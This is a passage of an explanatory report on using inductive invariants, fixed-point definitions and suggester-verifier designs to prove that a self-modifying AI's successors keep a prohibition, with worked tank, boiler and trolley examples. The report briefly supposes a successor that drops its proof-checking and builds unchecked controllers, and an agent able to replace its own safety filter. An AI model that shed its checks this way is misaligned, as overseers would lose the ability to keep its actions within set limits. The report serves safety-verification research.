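# Inductive invariants: how prohibitions pass from an agent to its successors

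## What does it mean to pass a prohibition on to a successor?

An inductive invariant is a condition that is true when a process starts, stays true after every permitted step, and rules out some forbidden event. If such a condition exists, the forbidden event never happens, however long the process runs. Computer scientists have used the idea since the late 1960s to prove programs correct. Some AI safety researchers have applied it to an agent that is about to build another agent, or rewrite its own program, and must make sure a prohibition will still hold afterwards. The new agent may build another in turn, and so on, and the first agent cannot inspect them all. But if the argument works, the first agent can show that its own next step keeps the condition true and leaves behind a successor that will show the same for the step after.

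### An agent and its successors

Suppose a program runs a boiler. Once a second it reads the gauges and picks an action, such as opening a valve, adding fuel or waiting. Its designers have given it one prohibition, that the pressure must never exceed ten bar. Unlike an ordinary controller, the program can also write a new controller and hand the boiler over to it. The new controller, which may be faster or have a better model of the boiler, can then write its own replacement.

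A successor is whichever agent acts next. It may be a newly built machine, the same machine with edited code, or the same machine with its code unchanged. These cases are the same for the purpose of a proof, because in each one the current agent picks an action, and some code that exists as a result of that action picks the next one. Self-modification is delegation to an agent on the same hardware, and leaving one's code alone is delegation to a copy. So an agent that cannot justify building an exact copy of itself cannot, by the same standard, justify continuing unchanged.

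A parent agent cannot vet a successor that is supposed to be an improvement by working out what it would do in every situation and refusing to build it if any of those actions would break the limit. This check works for a thermostat, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why it fails for a smarter successor. If the parent could compute in advance what the successor would do in every situation, the parent would already know everything the successor was going to come up with, and the successor would not be any smarter. This observation is usually called the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents cleverer than themselves.

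People can trust systems they cannot predict. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they had good reason to conclude that its moves would be aimed at winning.

The formal version of this attitude is roughly a rule about the form of the statements the parent may use. The parent may prove statements like "for every action the successor takes, the pressure stays below ten bar", but it may not rely on statements like "the successor will open valve 3 at noon". A proof of the general statement has to come from how the successor is built, for instance so that no command reaches the valves until a checking routine has passed it. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a capable successor. Soares and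 Fallenstein compare a military drone, which present-day verification methods could hold to its rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war, which they regard as a different problem altogether.

### Prohibitions and achievement goals

Reasoning about "every later generation" requires an object that contains them all. We use a history (also called a trace or execution in computer science), which is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where each state results from a single action in the previous one. If the process stops, the last state repeats forever. In the boiler example, a state must include the pressure, the valve settings and the code of the controller currently in charge. Replacing the controller is then one more step in the history, so a single history covers all the generations.

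In this picture, a goal is the set of histories that count as success. Goals come in two kinds, which Lamport (1977) distinguished in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. He was studying programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively, so he wanted proofs. He had to prove both that something will not happen, which he named safety, and that something must happen, which he named liveness. His worked example of safety resembles the boiler. One process puts messages into a buffer that can hold b of them, another takes messages out, and the number n in the buffer must satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b at every moment.

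Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces the pair to Robert Floyd's 1967 work, which showed how to prove that a program never stops with a wrong answer and how to prove that it stops. But few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed a more general form of both properties.

"Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm. "Never open the relief valve" is a safety property, even though following it could be dangerous. In this report, "prohibition" means a safety goal and "achievement goal" means a liveness goal.

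What separates them is whether a failure ever becomes visible. If an execution violates a safety property, Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, explains, one can tell by looking at a finite portion of it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the definitions in full. Write σ for an infinite history, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite history, and β for any infinite continuation. A goal P is a safety property if

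for every σ not in P, there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ is not in P.

In words: every failing history has a finite beginning after which nothing can rescue it. P is a liveness property if

for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

That is, however badly things have gone up to now, some continuation still counts as success.

Four goals show how the test works, and two of them do not land where one might expect.

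- *Never exceed the limit.* This is a prohibition. The moment the gauge reads 10.1 bar the goal has failed, and no amount of good conduct afterwards repairs it.
- *Press the button some day.* This is an achievement goal. After a million steps without a press, the next step may still be the one. Only the complete infinite history in which nobody ever presses it is a failure, and nobody is ever in a position to have seen all of that history.
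- *Press the button within five steps.* This sounds like an achievement and is a prohibition. Once five steps have gone by without a press, the goal has failed for good. Alpern and Schneider remark that a safety property can never require something to happen merely "sometime", and a deadline is no exception: what it forbids is that the fifth step should pass with the button still unpressed. A deadline of a billion steps would do just as well.
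- *Answer every request.* The word "every" makes this sound like a rule, but it is an achievement goal. Alpern and Schneider list it among their examples under the name of guaranteed service. A request that has waited for a year may get its answer tomorrow. Put a time limit of one hour on each answer and the goal becomes a prohibition.

The classification depends on how failure becomes apparent, not on how hard the goal is. An agent can often keep a prohibition by doing nothing. Lamport's example is the rule that two processes must never be in a critical section together, which a program satisfies if no process ever enters one. But the requirement to press the button within five steps is also a prohibition, and an agent that does nothing violates it.

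The phrase "some continuation" also covers continuations that physics would not allow, because β in Alpern and Schneider's definition ranges over all sequences of states. Suppose somebody melts the button down before anyone has pressed it. By the formal definition, "press the button some day" has still not failed, since there is a sequence of states in which the button reappears and is pressed. Anyone who considers only physically possible continuations will want to say that it has failed, and so will find that the achievement goal contains a prohibition ("do not destroy the button before pressing it").

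Many goals combine safety and liveness, such as "Press the button some day, and never exceed the limit." Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, let P be any goal, and let C be the set of histories in which, at every finite point, it is still possible to go on and satisfy P. C is a safety property because any history outside it has reached a point after which P can no longer be satisfied. C contains P, but it may also contain histories that never reach such a point and still fail P, like one in which the button can always be pressed but never is. Let the liveness property L be the set of all histories except those that are in C but fail P. Then a history is in P exactly when it is in both C and L.

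We still need to show that L is a liveness property. Let α be any finite history. If some continuation of α satisfies P, that continuation is in L. Otherwise, every continuation of α lies outside C, and so is in L by construction.

So whatever goal a designer writes down, part of it is a prohibition and the rest is an achievement goal. The split is not always informative. For "press the button some day", the prohibition half rules nothing out, because C contains every history. One should not read too much into the theorem either, because Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties if there are at least two possible states.

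The distinction between prohibitions and achievement goals matters in practice because they need different proofs, as Lamport emphasises and as Alpern and Schneider do too. An invariant can prove that agents never violate a prohibition, but proving that they eventually achieve a goal typically requires a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Without such a quantity, a chain of agents can run into the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves pressing the button to its successor.

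### Theories, consistency and soundness

An agent that approves successors based on proofs needs a formal theory to write the proofs in. A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a simple program can check whether a given text is a proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ.

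Proofs are finite strings of symbols, and one can code strings as numbers. A theory of numbers can therefore express facts about proofs, including proofs in that very theory. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "there is a proof of φ in T". Then T can also express its own consistency, the claim that it proves no contradiction. With ⊥ standing for some absurdity such as 0 = 1,

Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥.

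Soundness is a stronger demand. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. No single sentence of T expresses this in general, but T can express each instance of it, and the whole family of instances is the soundness schema:

□φ → φ, one sentence for each φ.

Anyone who uses a theory presumably believes that it is sound, or they would use another one. The surprise is how little of this belief the theory itself can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives Kurt Gödel's second theorem in words: a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols,

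if T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).

(The theorem also assumes that a program could list the axioms of T, which is true of any theory an agent could run on.) It follows from the theorem that a theory can be consistent without being sound. One example is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot refute the added axiom, so the new theory is consistent too. But the new theory proves the added axiom, which in that case is false.

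Martin Löb's theorem goes further and covers the soundness schema one instance at a time:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for those φ that it proves anyway. Gödel's result is the special case in which φ is ⊥. Con(T) amounts to the sentence □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥. People can believe in the soundness of Peano Arithmetic without paradox, and stronger theories do prove it consistent. But those theories cannot prove their own consistency, so they face the same difficulty.

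Agents face a problem called the Löbian obstacle. A parent that reasons in a formal theory T may know that its successor acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and still be unable to conclude in T that the successor's actions are safe.

### Tiling

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) sets out the problem by describing agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents, with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn. An agent's decision rule tiles if it approves successors with the same rule, without end. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky compares this to identical tiles repeating across a plane. Only the rule for approving actions has to repeat. The rest of the agent (its speed, its model of the boiler, its methods for finding good plans) may change from one generation to the next, and there would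 be little point in building successors if nothing could change.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody expects a real AI system to do all of its thinking in Peano Arithmetic. They defend formal logic as a starting point, arguing that engineers already use it where they want extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that building something smarter than oneself calls for at least as much care. They add that many of the Gödelian difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, are more hopeful about leaving logic behind. Following an observation by Stuart Armstrong, they hold that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. The two claims do not flatly contradict each other, since much depends on which probabilistic system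 is meant, but they suggest different expectations about where the obstacle lies.

Demski and colleagues also change the definition slightly. For them, a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so the test is what the agent would prefer, not only what it would permit. They add that a desirable property does not usually tile on its own, because any other property that the argument relies on has to tile as well. This holds on either definition. Suppose that the first boiler controller keeps the pressure down because it checks a proof before each action. A successor that inherits the pressure limit but drops the checking may behave well for a while and then build another controller that does not. To carry the prohibition forward, the condition must therefore cover the code that will choose the next controller as well as the pressure.

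## How does an inductive invariant prove that something never happens?

In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) drew a program as a flowchart and attached a proposition, such as "n is a positive integer here", to each line between two commands. He then required a proof for each command that if the proposition on the line leading in is true, the proposition on the line leading out will be true too. If the proposition at the entrance is true, induction on the number of commands executed shows that every later proposition is true when the program reaches it, so nobody has to follow a complete run.

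Floyd mostly wanted to know what is true when a program finishes. In *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, Manna and Pnueli (1984) recommended a version of the method for programs that may run forever, and remarked that almost every work on verifying concurrent programs had suggested it in some form. *STeP* (Manna, Anuchitanukul and colleagues, 1994) describes a computer system that helps people carry out these proofs, and states the method as a rule with three premises.

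Let I be a condition on single states. To prove that a forbidden event never happens, it is enough to prove three things about I:

- *Start.* Every possible initial state satisfies I.
- *Preservation.* If a state satisfies I, so does every state that an allowed step can lead to from there.
- *Exclusion.* The forbidden event does not occur in any state that satisfies I.

In symbols, with s′ for the state after s:

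Init(s) → I(s)

I(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → I(s′)

I(s) → ¬Bad(s)

The rule has hardly changed since. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) uses the same three conditions under the names initiation, consecution and safety.

The premises are enough to rule out the forbidden event. Suppose they hold and the event still happens in some state of a history s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. By exclusion, that state does not satisfy I, so there is an earliest state that does not satisfy I. It cannot be s₀, which satisfies I by the start premise, so it has a predecessor. The predecessor satisfies I because it comes before the earliest state that does not. An allowed step has therefore led from a state that satisfies I to one that does not, which contradicts preservation.

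Start and exclusion each concern one state at a time, and preservation concerns a state and the next one. No premise covers more than one step, yet the conclusion covers the whole of an infinite history. A technique called k-induction uses more steps: one assumes that the condition has held for k states in a row and shows that it holds in the next. *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019) includes a theorem that a k-step invariant strong enough to exclude the bad states exists if and only if such a one-step invariant does. Using more steps may make a proof easier to find, but it can't prove safety for any system that one-step induction can't.

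### A tank and its agents

A tank holds 4 units of water, and the level must never exceed 10. One agent at a time controls the tank. It adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 units and then installs a successor, which may be a copy of itself. Each agent is either checked or unchecked. A checked agent never adds an amount that would take the level above 10, and it installs only checked agents. An unchecked agent may add any of the four amounts and install any agent. The first agent is checked.

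A state consists of the level and the agent now installed, so the initial state is (4, checked).

The obvious candidate for I, "the level is at most 10", is true at the start and excludes an overflow, but a step can break it. The state (9, unchecked) satisfies the candidate, and from there the agent can add 3 units and leave the level at 12. The candidate is still true in every state of every history, because the first agent is checked and so no unchecked agent ever takes charge.

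The candidate fails even though the state (9, unchecked) never comes up, because preservation is a claim about all the states that satisfy the condition, and "the level is at most 10" doesn't restrict which agent is installed. People who verify programs call a state like (9, unchecked) a counterexample to induction. *CIll* (2026) points out that if a condition holds in every reachable state but is not inductive, all of its counterexamples must be unreachable, because otherwise some history could reach one and violate the condition in the next step. The failed premise therefore shows that the candidate omits whatever prevents the overflow, not that the tank will overflow.

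(k-induction does not rescue the candidate either. An unchecked agent at level 9 can add nothing and leave a copy of itself for as many generations as you like before one of the copies adds 3.)

The remedy is to strengthen the condition, which means replacing it with one that implies it and is inductive. Let I be

the level is at most 10, and the installed agent is checked.

The start premise holds because 4 is at most 10 and the first agent is checked. Exclusion holds because a level of at most 10 is not an overflow. We have to prove preservation level by level.

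| Level now | Checked agent may add | Highest level it can leave | Unchecked agent may add | Highest level it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 | 10 | 0 to 3 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 to 2 | 10 | 0 to 3 | 11 |
| 9 | 0 or 1 | 10 | 0 to 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 3 | 13 |

Only the checked agent matters now, because I rules out the other one. Whatever the level, a checked agent leaves it at 10 or below, and it leaves a checked successor. So the new state satisfies I, and the tank never overflows. (Adding nothing is always open to a checked agent here, so it always has an allowed action. Not every example is so obliging.)

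Both halves of I are needed. "The installed agent is checked" is preserved on its own, but it does not exclude an overflow, because a checked agent could be in charge of a tank at level 12. "The level is at most 10" excludes the overflow but is not preserved on its own. In *Proving Invariances*, Manna (2008) describes a way to prove the halves in turn, which he calls incremental proof. One first proves that the installed agent is always checked, then assumes this when proving that the level stays at 10 or below.

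### Finding a strong enough condition

Finding stronger conditions like this one takes work. Manna and Pnueli (1995), in *Invariance*, call it the creative step of the method, and Tiwari, Rueß and colleagues (2001) write that it usually requires examining failed proofs in minute detail.

Manna states that the rule is complete, meaning that if a condition holds in every state a program can reach, then some inductive condition implies it. One can take I to be "this state is reachable". The initial states are reachable, a step from a reachable state leads to a reachable state, and if the forbidden event never happens, then it does not occur in a reachable state. This choice does not help someone who does not yet know whether the event can happen, because proving exclusion for this I is the original problem. There is also no general method for finding a more useful I. For most interesting kinds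 of system, according to *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020), no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable invariant exists.

Still, it often works to start from the failure and reason backwards. Manna and colleagues demonstrate this on Peterson's algorithm, which keeps two processes from using a shared resource at once. Each process raises a flag when it wants the resource, then writes its own number into a shared variable s. If both flags are up, the process that wrote last has to wait. The prohibition, "the two processes are never both using the resource", is true but not inductive. Suppose process 2 is using the resource, process 1 is waiting, and s is 2. This state satisfies the prohibition, but process 1 may go in and violate it. So their system adds the condition that s is not 2 whenever process 1 is waiting and process 2 is using the resource,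 and the same condition with the processes swapped. With these conditions and two facts about the flags, which the system also finds automatically, the proof succeeds.

The same procedure works on the tank. An unchecked agent can overflow it in one step from level 8, 9 or 10, so we exclude unchecked agents at those levels. An unchecked agent at level 7 cannot cause an overflow itself, but it can add 3 units and leave another unchecked agent in charge at level 10. So we also have to exclude unchecked agents at levels 5 to 7, then at levels 2 to 4, because those can lead to levels 5 to 7, and finally at 0 and 1. After four rounds, the remaining condition is "the level is at most 10, and the installed agent is checked".

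The condition we had to add in the tank example is about the agent, and no condition on the water could have replaced it. Floyd could leave the program out of his propositions because its text stayed the same throughout the run, but successors may run different programs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, model this by letting an action specify both what the agent does to the outside world and its next internal state. If the invariant I doesn't restrict the agent's code, preservation has to hold for every program that could be in charge, including the worst one.

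Sometimes every program preserves the invariant. If the tank had an overflow pipe at level 10 that no agent could block, "the level is at most 10" would be inductive without any mention of agents. The invariant has to describe the agent's design if some installable agent can break the prohibition or install another agent that can.

Engineers already use the rule, on a more modest scale, for systems that change themselves while running. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) applies it to MongoRaftReconfig, a protocol that lets a distributed system change its own configuration. A single inductive invariant implies both of the properties that had to be proved.

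### When is an agent checked?

The tank proof relied on the statement that a checked agent installs only checked agents. As a definition, this looks circular because it defines "checked" in terms of itself. But we cannot leave the clause out, because the definition would then allow the boiler controller that behaves well itself but builds one that does not.

The circular definition does not settle which agents are checked. Suppose that no agent is checked. Every agent leaves some successor, and that successor is not checked, so no agent meets the definition, and the assumption is consistent with it. But it is just as consistent to say that a cautious agent that always installs copies of itself is checked.

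One solution is to compare code. Let V be the text of a particular checking routine, and call an agent checked if its program contains V, character for character, in a place where every command to the valve and every new agent has to pass through it. This defines "checked" by a program's text, without using the word itself. V allows an addition only if the level will stay at 10 or below, and allows a new agent only if that agent also contains V in the right place. Somebody now has to prove, as a theorem about V, that checked agents install only checked agents, because this is no longer part of the definition.

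V needs its own text to make the comparison, and it can read the copy in the computer's memory. It cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, because that quotation would have to include another quotation, and so on. The main drawback of comparing code is that V rejects any successor whose copy of V is different, even if the only change makes it faster. The rest of the agent can change freely.

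The alternative is a fixed-point definition, which looks at what agents do and ignores how their code is written. For any set X of agents, let F(X) be the set of agents that, at every level from 0 to 10, add only amounts that keep the level at 10 or below and install only members of X. The circular definition then amounts to the equation X = F(X). As we saw, the empty set is a solution. We want the largest solution, and we can get to it in stages. Let

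C₀ = all agents, and Cₙ₊₁ = F(Cₙ).

C₁ contains the agents that never overfill the tank themselves. C₂ contains the agents that never overfill it and install only agents in C₁. In general, Cₙ₊₁ contains the agents that never overfill it and install only agents in Cₙ. Say that an agent is checked if it belongs to Cₙ for every n. This definition is not circular, because each Cₙ₊₁ is defined from the set before it. It also follows that checked agents install only checked agents, as we wanted. If an agent belongs to every Cₙ₊₁, then the agents it installs belong to every Cₙ.

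This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which guarantees that an equation like X = F(X) has a largest and a smallest solution whenever enlarging X never shrinks F(X). *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* derives the invariant rule from the same theorem. The smallest solution would be useless here because it is empty. It admits an agent only on the basis of successors already admitted, and since every agent has a successor, no agent could be admitted first.

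To show that a given agent A is checked, it is enough to find a set X that contains A and satisfies X ⊆ F(X), meaning that no member of X ever overfills the tank or installs an agent from outside X. We have X ⊆ C₀, and if X ⊆ Cₙ, then X ⊆ F(Cₙ) = Cₙ₊₁, so by induction every stage contains X. For example, if A always adds nothing and installs B, and B always adds nothing and installs A, then X = {A, B} works. The argument is sound even though each agent is checked because the other is, since an overflow would have to happen after some finite number of generations, and the stages rule out every such number.

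The fixed-point definition allows a successor with completely new code, including a better checking routine, but it gives up the simple test. A short program can check whether two texts match, while no program can determine for every possible agent whether it belongs to the largest solution. The parent therefore needs a proof about the particular successor it is considering. This proof may be easy if the successor follows a simple fixed rule. It is harder if the successor will itself approve new agents on the basis of proofs.

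### What each generation has to prove

The designers prove start and exclusion once, before anything runs. What is left for the agents is preservation, and each of them has to deal only with its own step. An agent in state s that is considering an action must show the following, which we call its one-step obligation:

if s satisfies I, then every state that could result from the action, including the successor it leaves, satisfies I.

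The agent may assume that s satisfies I, because its predecessor's step (or the start premise, for the first agent) guarantees this. In the tank, an agent at level 8 that wants to add 2 units and hand over to a new agent B has to show that 8 + 2 is at most 10 and that B is checked. It does not have to know how much B will add, or anything about the agent B will install except that it will be checked. B will have its own obligation, with a new level and a new candidate.

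If "checked" means containing V, the designers can prove preservation in advance for all levels and all agents that contain V. Each agent then only has to do the addition and compare the texts. The fixed-point definition requires new work whenever a parent wants to install an agent of a new design.

The proof does not depend on the number of generations. By Manna's count, proving that a condition is inductive takes one proof for the initial states and one for each kind of step in the program, however long the program runs. An agent that instead tried to follow every possible sequence of additions would have to check up to 4¹⁰ sequences, over a million, to cover ten generations, and it would still have learned nothing about the eleventh.

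A single obligation can be hard to meet. If B is a large and complicated program, the proof that B is checked may be very long, and if each generation is more complicated than the last, the proofs may keep getting longer. But the thousandth agent has no more to prove than the first would have had to prove to install the same successor.

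## How does a suggester-verifier agent keep a prohibition and still act?

To install a successor with new code, a parent needs a proof that the successor will keep the invariant. Finding such a proof may take as much ingenuity as designing the successor, but checking a finished proof is routine. Fallenstein and Soares therefore split the agent into two programs. A clever suggester proposes an action and writes a proof. A simple verifier, the only part that has to be trusted, checks the proof and decides whether the action goes ahead.

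### One decision

The model covers a single decision. The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a, each from a finite list. An action includes the agent's next internal state, so "open the valve and install B" is one action. A function EU gives each pair of observation and action an expected utility between 0 and 1, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The agent also has a fallback policy f, a program that returns a default action f(o) for every observation o.

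The decision then goes as follows:

1. The agent makes the observation o.
2. The suggester receives o and returns either an action a together with a proof, or an error.
3. The verifier checks whether the text is a valid proof, in the theory T, of the required statement about o and a.
4. If it is, the agent does a. If it isn't, or if the suggester returned an error, the agent does f(o).

The required statement is the target theorem:

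EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) write the whole agent as a three-line program that runs the suggester, outputs its command if the verifier accepts the proof, and otherwise outputs the default. The proof must show that the proposed action is at least as good as the default.

A bad suggester can waste the agent's opportunities, but it cannot push the agent below the default, because the verifier stands between its proposals and the world. (The model assumes that the suggester always returns something. A real one would need a time limit, since an agent that is still waiting for a proposal isn't carrying out its fallback either.)

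The agent never has to calculate EU. Fallenstein and Soares assume only that it has a definition of EU in the language of set theory. A proof can compare two quantities without finding the value of either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change, whatever the exact utilities are.

The target theorem requires only that an action match the default, not that it be the best one. Fallenstein and Soares explain this lower standard with a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Nobody can write down a fallback policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, but "do nothing" is easy to write down and unlikely to destroy the world. The fallback and the verifier are meant to make the AI almost certainly not destructive,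 and the suggester is meant to make it probably beneficial.

If the theorems of T are true, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as its fallback, so a bad fallback makes the guarantee weak. For example, if the fallback would flood the basement, the verifier will accept an action that floods it slightly less.

### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the action a installs a successor that is also a suggester-verifier agent, with its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy f′. Write π′(o′) for what this successor will do after its observation o′, and EU′ for the expected utility of its actions. The parent wants to prove the target theorem for a. Fallenstein and Soares derive it from three premises, each of which the parent has to prove in T.

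*The successor's behaviour determines the value of the action.* After a, the successor makes the observation o′ with probability P(o′) and then does π′(o′). There is also some probability P(∗) that the successor won't get to act on an observation at all, for instance because a fire has destroyed its hardware. With u∗ for the value of that outcome,

(1) EU(o, a) = P(∗)·u∗ + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

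*The new fallback is at least as good as the old one.* If the successor were to use its fallback whatever it observed, the result would be worth at least as much as the parent's own default action:

(2) P(∗)·u∗ + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

*The successor does at least as well as its own fallback.* For every observation o′,

(3) EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

The target theorem follows by arithmetic. Replacing f′(o′) with π′(o′) in every term on the left of (2) cannot make the sum smaller, by (3), and the new sum is EU(o, a), by (1). So EU(o, a) is at least EU(o, f(o)).

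Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which the parent's default action is worth 0.60.

| What happens after the action | Probability | Value if the successor uses its fallback | Value of what it actually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It observes a low reading | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| It observes a high reading | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its hardware fails | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.67 |

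The parent has to know that the third column averages at least 0.60 and that each entry in the fourth column is at least as large as the one beside it in the third. It doesn't have to know the exact values in the fourth column, so the design suits a successor that is smarter than its parent.

Each generation uses the value of its fallback as a minimum for the next. The parent must not go below 0.60, and it may install the successor only if the successor's fallback is worth at least that on average. The successor then applies the same rule to the agent it installs, using the value of its own fallback as the minimum. The minimum can rise if some generation finds a better fallback. Kumar and Fallenstein mention an agent that can "ratchet up a minimum utility requirement" in this way.

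But this floor holds only on average. In the table, a high reading leaves the successor with a fallback worth 0.5, and from then on the successor only has to match 0.5. That is acceptable for an agent that made a reasonable bet and lost, but a prohibition has to hold even after bad luck.

### The check for a prohibition

For a plain prohibition, the verifier can drop the averages and require a proof of the one-step obligation, which is that taking action a in a state that satisfies I can lead only to states that also satisfy I.

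The expected-utility version gives much the same protection with suitable utilities. Suppose a history has utility 1 if the forbidden event never happens in it and 0 if it does, and the fallback has expected utility exactly 1 in every state that satisfies I. An average of utilities that are at most 1 can equal 1 only if every outcome with positive probability has utility 1, so good outcomes can no longer make up for bad ones, and meeting the utility floor is the same as satisfying the invariant.

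The three premises have counterparts. First, the action a must lead only to states in which the physical part of I holds and the new successor is in charge. Hardware failure counts as one of these outcomes, so unless the designers assume that the hardware works, the physical part must also hold after a failure and keep holding with no agent in charge. Second, the successor's fallback must preserve I when started from any of those states. Third, whatever the successor actually does must preserve I.

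The parent can hope to prove the first counterpart from a model of the tank or the boiler and the code it is about to install. The second concerns a short program written to be easy to reason about. If the successor inherits the old fallback unchanged, the designers may already have proved it. The third concerns a clever program that the parent cannot predict, but the parent can still establish a lot by reading its code. Whatever its suggester proposes, the successor either uses its fallback, which the second counterpart covers, or takes an action for which its verifier has accepted a proof that the action keeps I.

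The parent has now shown that a proof exists, but it has not yet proved the third premise, which requires that the action actually keep I. To infer this from the proof's existence, the parent needs an instance of the soundness schema for the successor's theory. By Löb's theorem, it cannot in general prove that instance if both agents use the same theory.

### Why every state needs a safe move

The tank example was easier than the general case because adding nothing was always safe. The preservation premise covers only steps the agent is allowed to take, so it holds trivially in any state where the rules forbid every action. But the physical process continues even if the agent has found no allowed action.

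A trolley rolls towards a wall that it must never hit. At each step its agent raises the speed by 1, keeps it, or lowers it by 1 (never below 0), and the trolley then moves that many metres. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed, and take "d is at least 0" as the invariant. A trolley 1 metre from the wall at speed 3 satisfies the invariant, but even if the agent brakes, the trolley moves 2 metres and crashes. A verifier would correctly reject every proposal in this state, but that would not prevent the crash.

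The invariant has to leave room to stop. A trolley that brakes at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 metres, so let the invariant be

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

Braking preserves this. The speed falls to v − 1, the distance falls to d − (v − 1), and

d − (v − 1) ≥ v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2,

which is the same condition for the new speed. (A trolley at speed 0 stays where it is.) So every state that satisfies the new invariant has a known safe move, and the state that caused the trouble no longer satisfies it, because stopping from speed 3 takes 3 metres.

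Because the agent can fall back on braking, the suggester can propose more ambitious actions. At speed 3 and 10 metres from the wall, it can propose speeding up to 4. That leaves 6 metres, exactly the stopping distance from speed 4, so the action can be proved safe. At 9 metres, the same proposal would leave only 5 metres, and the verifier would reject it. The agent would then brake even though it could safely have kept its speed, which is acceptable because the fallback only has to be safe.

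Control engineers have long worked with control-invariant sets, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines as sets of states from each of which some available action leads to another state in the set. The definition of a checked agent required that everything the agent may do keeps the level at 10 or below, whereas control invariance requires only that at least one available action keeps the state in the set. A suggester-verifier agent needs the first condition to hold for every proposal its verifier lets through, and it needs the second so that it always has a fallback.

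The paper's running example is a car on a race track, with limits on its acceleration and turning. The largest set of states from which the car can stay on the track shrinks inwards from the edges as speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away. The trolley's invariant has the same shape in one dimension.

Engineers use such sets to build safety filters. Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter as having a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action is safe, and a scheme for intervening when it isn't. The simplest kind calculates which state the proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback replaces it. This is nearly the three-line program, except that the filter does a calculation where the suggester-verifier agent checks a proof. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*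 (2026) points out, the filter works independently of the policy that proposes actions, so engineers can put one around a learned controller without needing to understand how it chooses them.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) includes a theorem that holds for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor can predict accurately whether that policy will keep the system safe. A weak fallback makes the system more restricted but not less safe, because the filter steps in more often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. In an extreme case, the trolley's fallback is to keep its present speed. This is safe only at speed 0, so the filter blocks the first attempt to speed up, and the trolley stays at rest and never hits the wall.

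According to *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), slowing down works well as a fallback for many robots because a sequence of decelerating moves brings them to a state where they can safely stay. An aircraft in flight has no such state nearby, so doing nothing would be a poor fallback for it.

A fallback limits an agent very little if the agent rarely needs it. *SEVerA* (2026) describes agents that use language models and check the models' outputs against formal conditions. One of them adds annotations to programs so that an automatic verifier can prove the programs correct. If the model's attempts keep failing the check, the agent uses a fallback output that still meets the condition. This happened in 5.1% of cases on one set of problems and 7.9% on another. These tasks come with precise specifications, and agents would presumably need the fallback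 more often where a proposal requires a long proof about the physical world.

A safety filter usually stays in place while the car or robot changes state. An agent that can replace itself could also replace its filter, so its move is safe only if it leaves a checked successor as well as a safe physical state. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) describe an application of their work to a system that can replace all of itself, including the replacement mechanism, and still always satisfy some safety property.

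### When the fallback is to stay the same

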